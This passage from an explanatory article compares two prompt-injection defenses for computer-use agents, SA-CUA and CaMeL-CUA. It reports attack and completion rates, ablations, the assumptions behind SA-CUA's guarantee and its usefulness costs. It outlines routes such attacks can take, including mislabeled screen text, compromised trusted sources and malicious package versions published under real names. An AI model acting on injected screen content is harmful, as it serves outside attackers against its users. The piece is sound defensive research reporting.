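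SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the RedTeamCUA tasks and CaMeL-CUA completed 18.5%. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, they completed 81.5% and 27.7%. No attack succeeded against either system in either setup. Seip and colleagues rewrote the attacks to make them harder to recognise, for instance by removing capital letters and web addresses that showed it was a test.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL-CUA, because SA-CUA's designers adapted it to their own setup, and Foerster and colleagues had found that its results depend mostly on how capable the planner is. But that alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Seip and colleagues report that CaMeL-CUA largely failed to extract data from the screen, which many of these tasks require.

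Covering the text on the screen provides most of SA-CUA's protection. In another test, the researchers kept the covered screen but removed the value checks and the rule against clicking in covered regions. Attacks then succeeded on only 1.5% of the RedTeamCUA tasks and 3.8% of the false-value tasks. The checks deal with the attacks that need only one false value.

### What the guarantee assumes

SA-CUA's zeros are not just test results, since the design is meant to stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. That guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

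- **The labels are correct.** If a rule reveals text that a stranger can write, the planner reads it like any other agent. Even if the 160 screens were a random sample, finding no leak would be compatible with leaks on about 2% of screens.
- **The trusted sources are sound.** As noted earlier, the guarantee doesn't cover a break-in at a website or contact on the user's list. In the tests, SA-CUA also used GitHub to confirm the names of software projects, although anyone can publish there.
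- **The right name leads to the right thing.** The check confirms that termcolor is a suitable package, not that its latest version is safe. When attackers published malicious versions of Nx, they used its real name.
- **The user's request is specific.** A vague request leaves nothing trustworthy to check a value against.

The guarantee also covers only manipulation by outsiders, so an agent that posts confidential information on a public forum by mistake breaks none of SA-CUA's rules. An attacker can still make a task fail by supplying a value that doesn't pass the check.

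### Do these designs cost too much usefulness?

For CaMeL-CUA, the objection seems right at present. Few people would use an agent that completes one task in five, however safe it is.

SA-CUA's results are more mixed. On the RedTeamCUA tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 46% to zero, but its completion rate fell by nine percentage points. That is a good trade for anyone whose agent can reach valuable data. On the two tests without attacks, it completed only a little over half as many tasks as the ordinary agent. It also used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times with caching, which discounts text the model has already processed.

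These drawbacks should shrink somewhat. SA-CUA hid a smaller share of trusted content with the stronger model, and Seip and colleagues think that training a planner for the design might shorten its long instructions. Loosening the rules does not reliably raise task completion. When the researchers removed the value checks and the click rule, completion rose from 80.0% to 98.5% on the RedTeamCUA tasks in a single run, but it fell by 5 to 24 percentage points on the other four tests, partly because the agent could no longer uncover buttons it needed.

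Any such guarantee also limits which tasks an agent can complete. If a user asks an agent to buy a laptop that meets certain conditions, the seller's own description may be the only evidence that a laptop meets them. The agent then can't finish the job without trusting a stranger's claims.

A well-trained model such as Opus 5 avoids this loss because it can read the description and use its judgment. Such a model is probably the better choice when mistakes do little harm and can be undone, especially if it has a detector and few permissions. The stricter design makes more sense when one successful attack could empty an account or expose a company's files, because even a very low success rate adds up over thousands of tasks.
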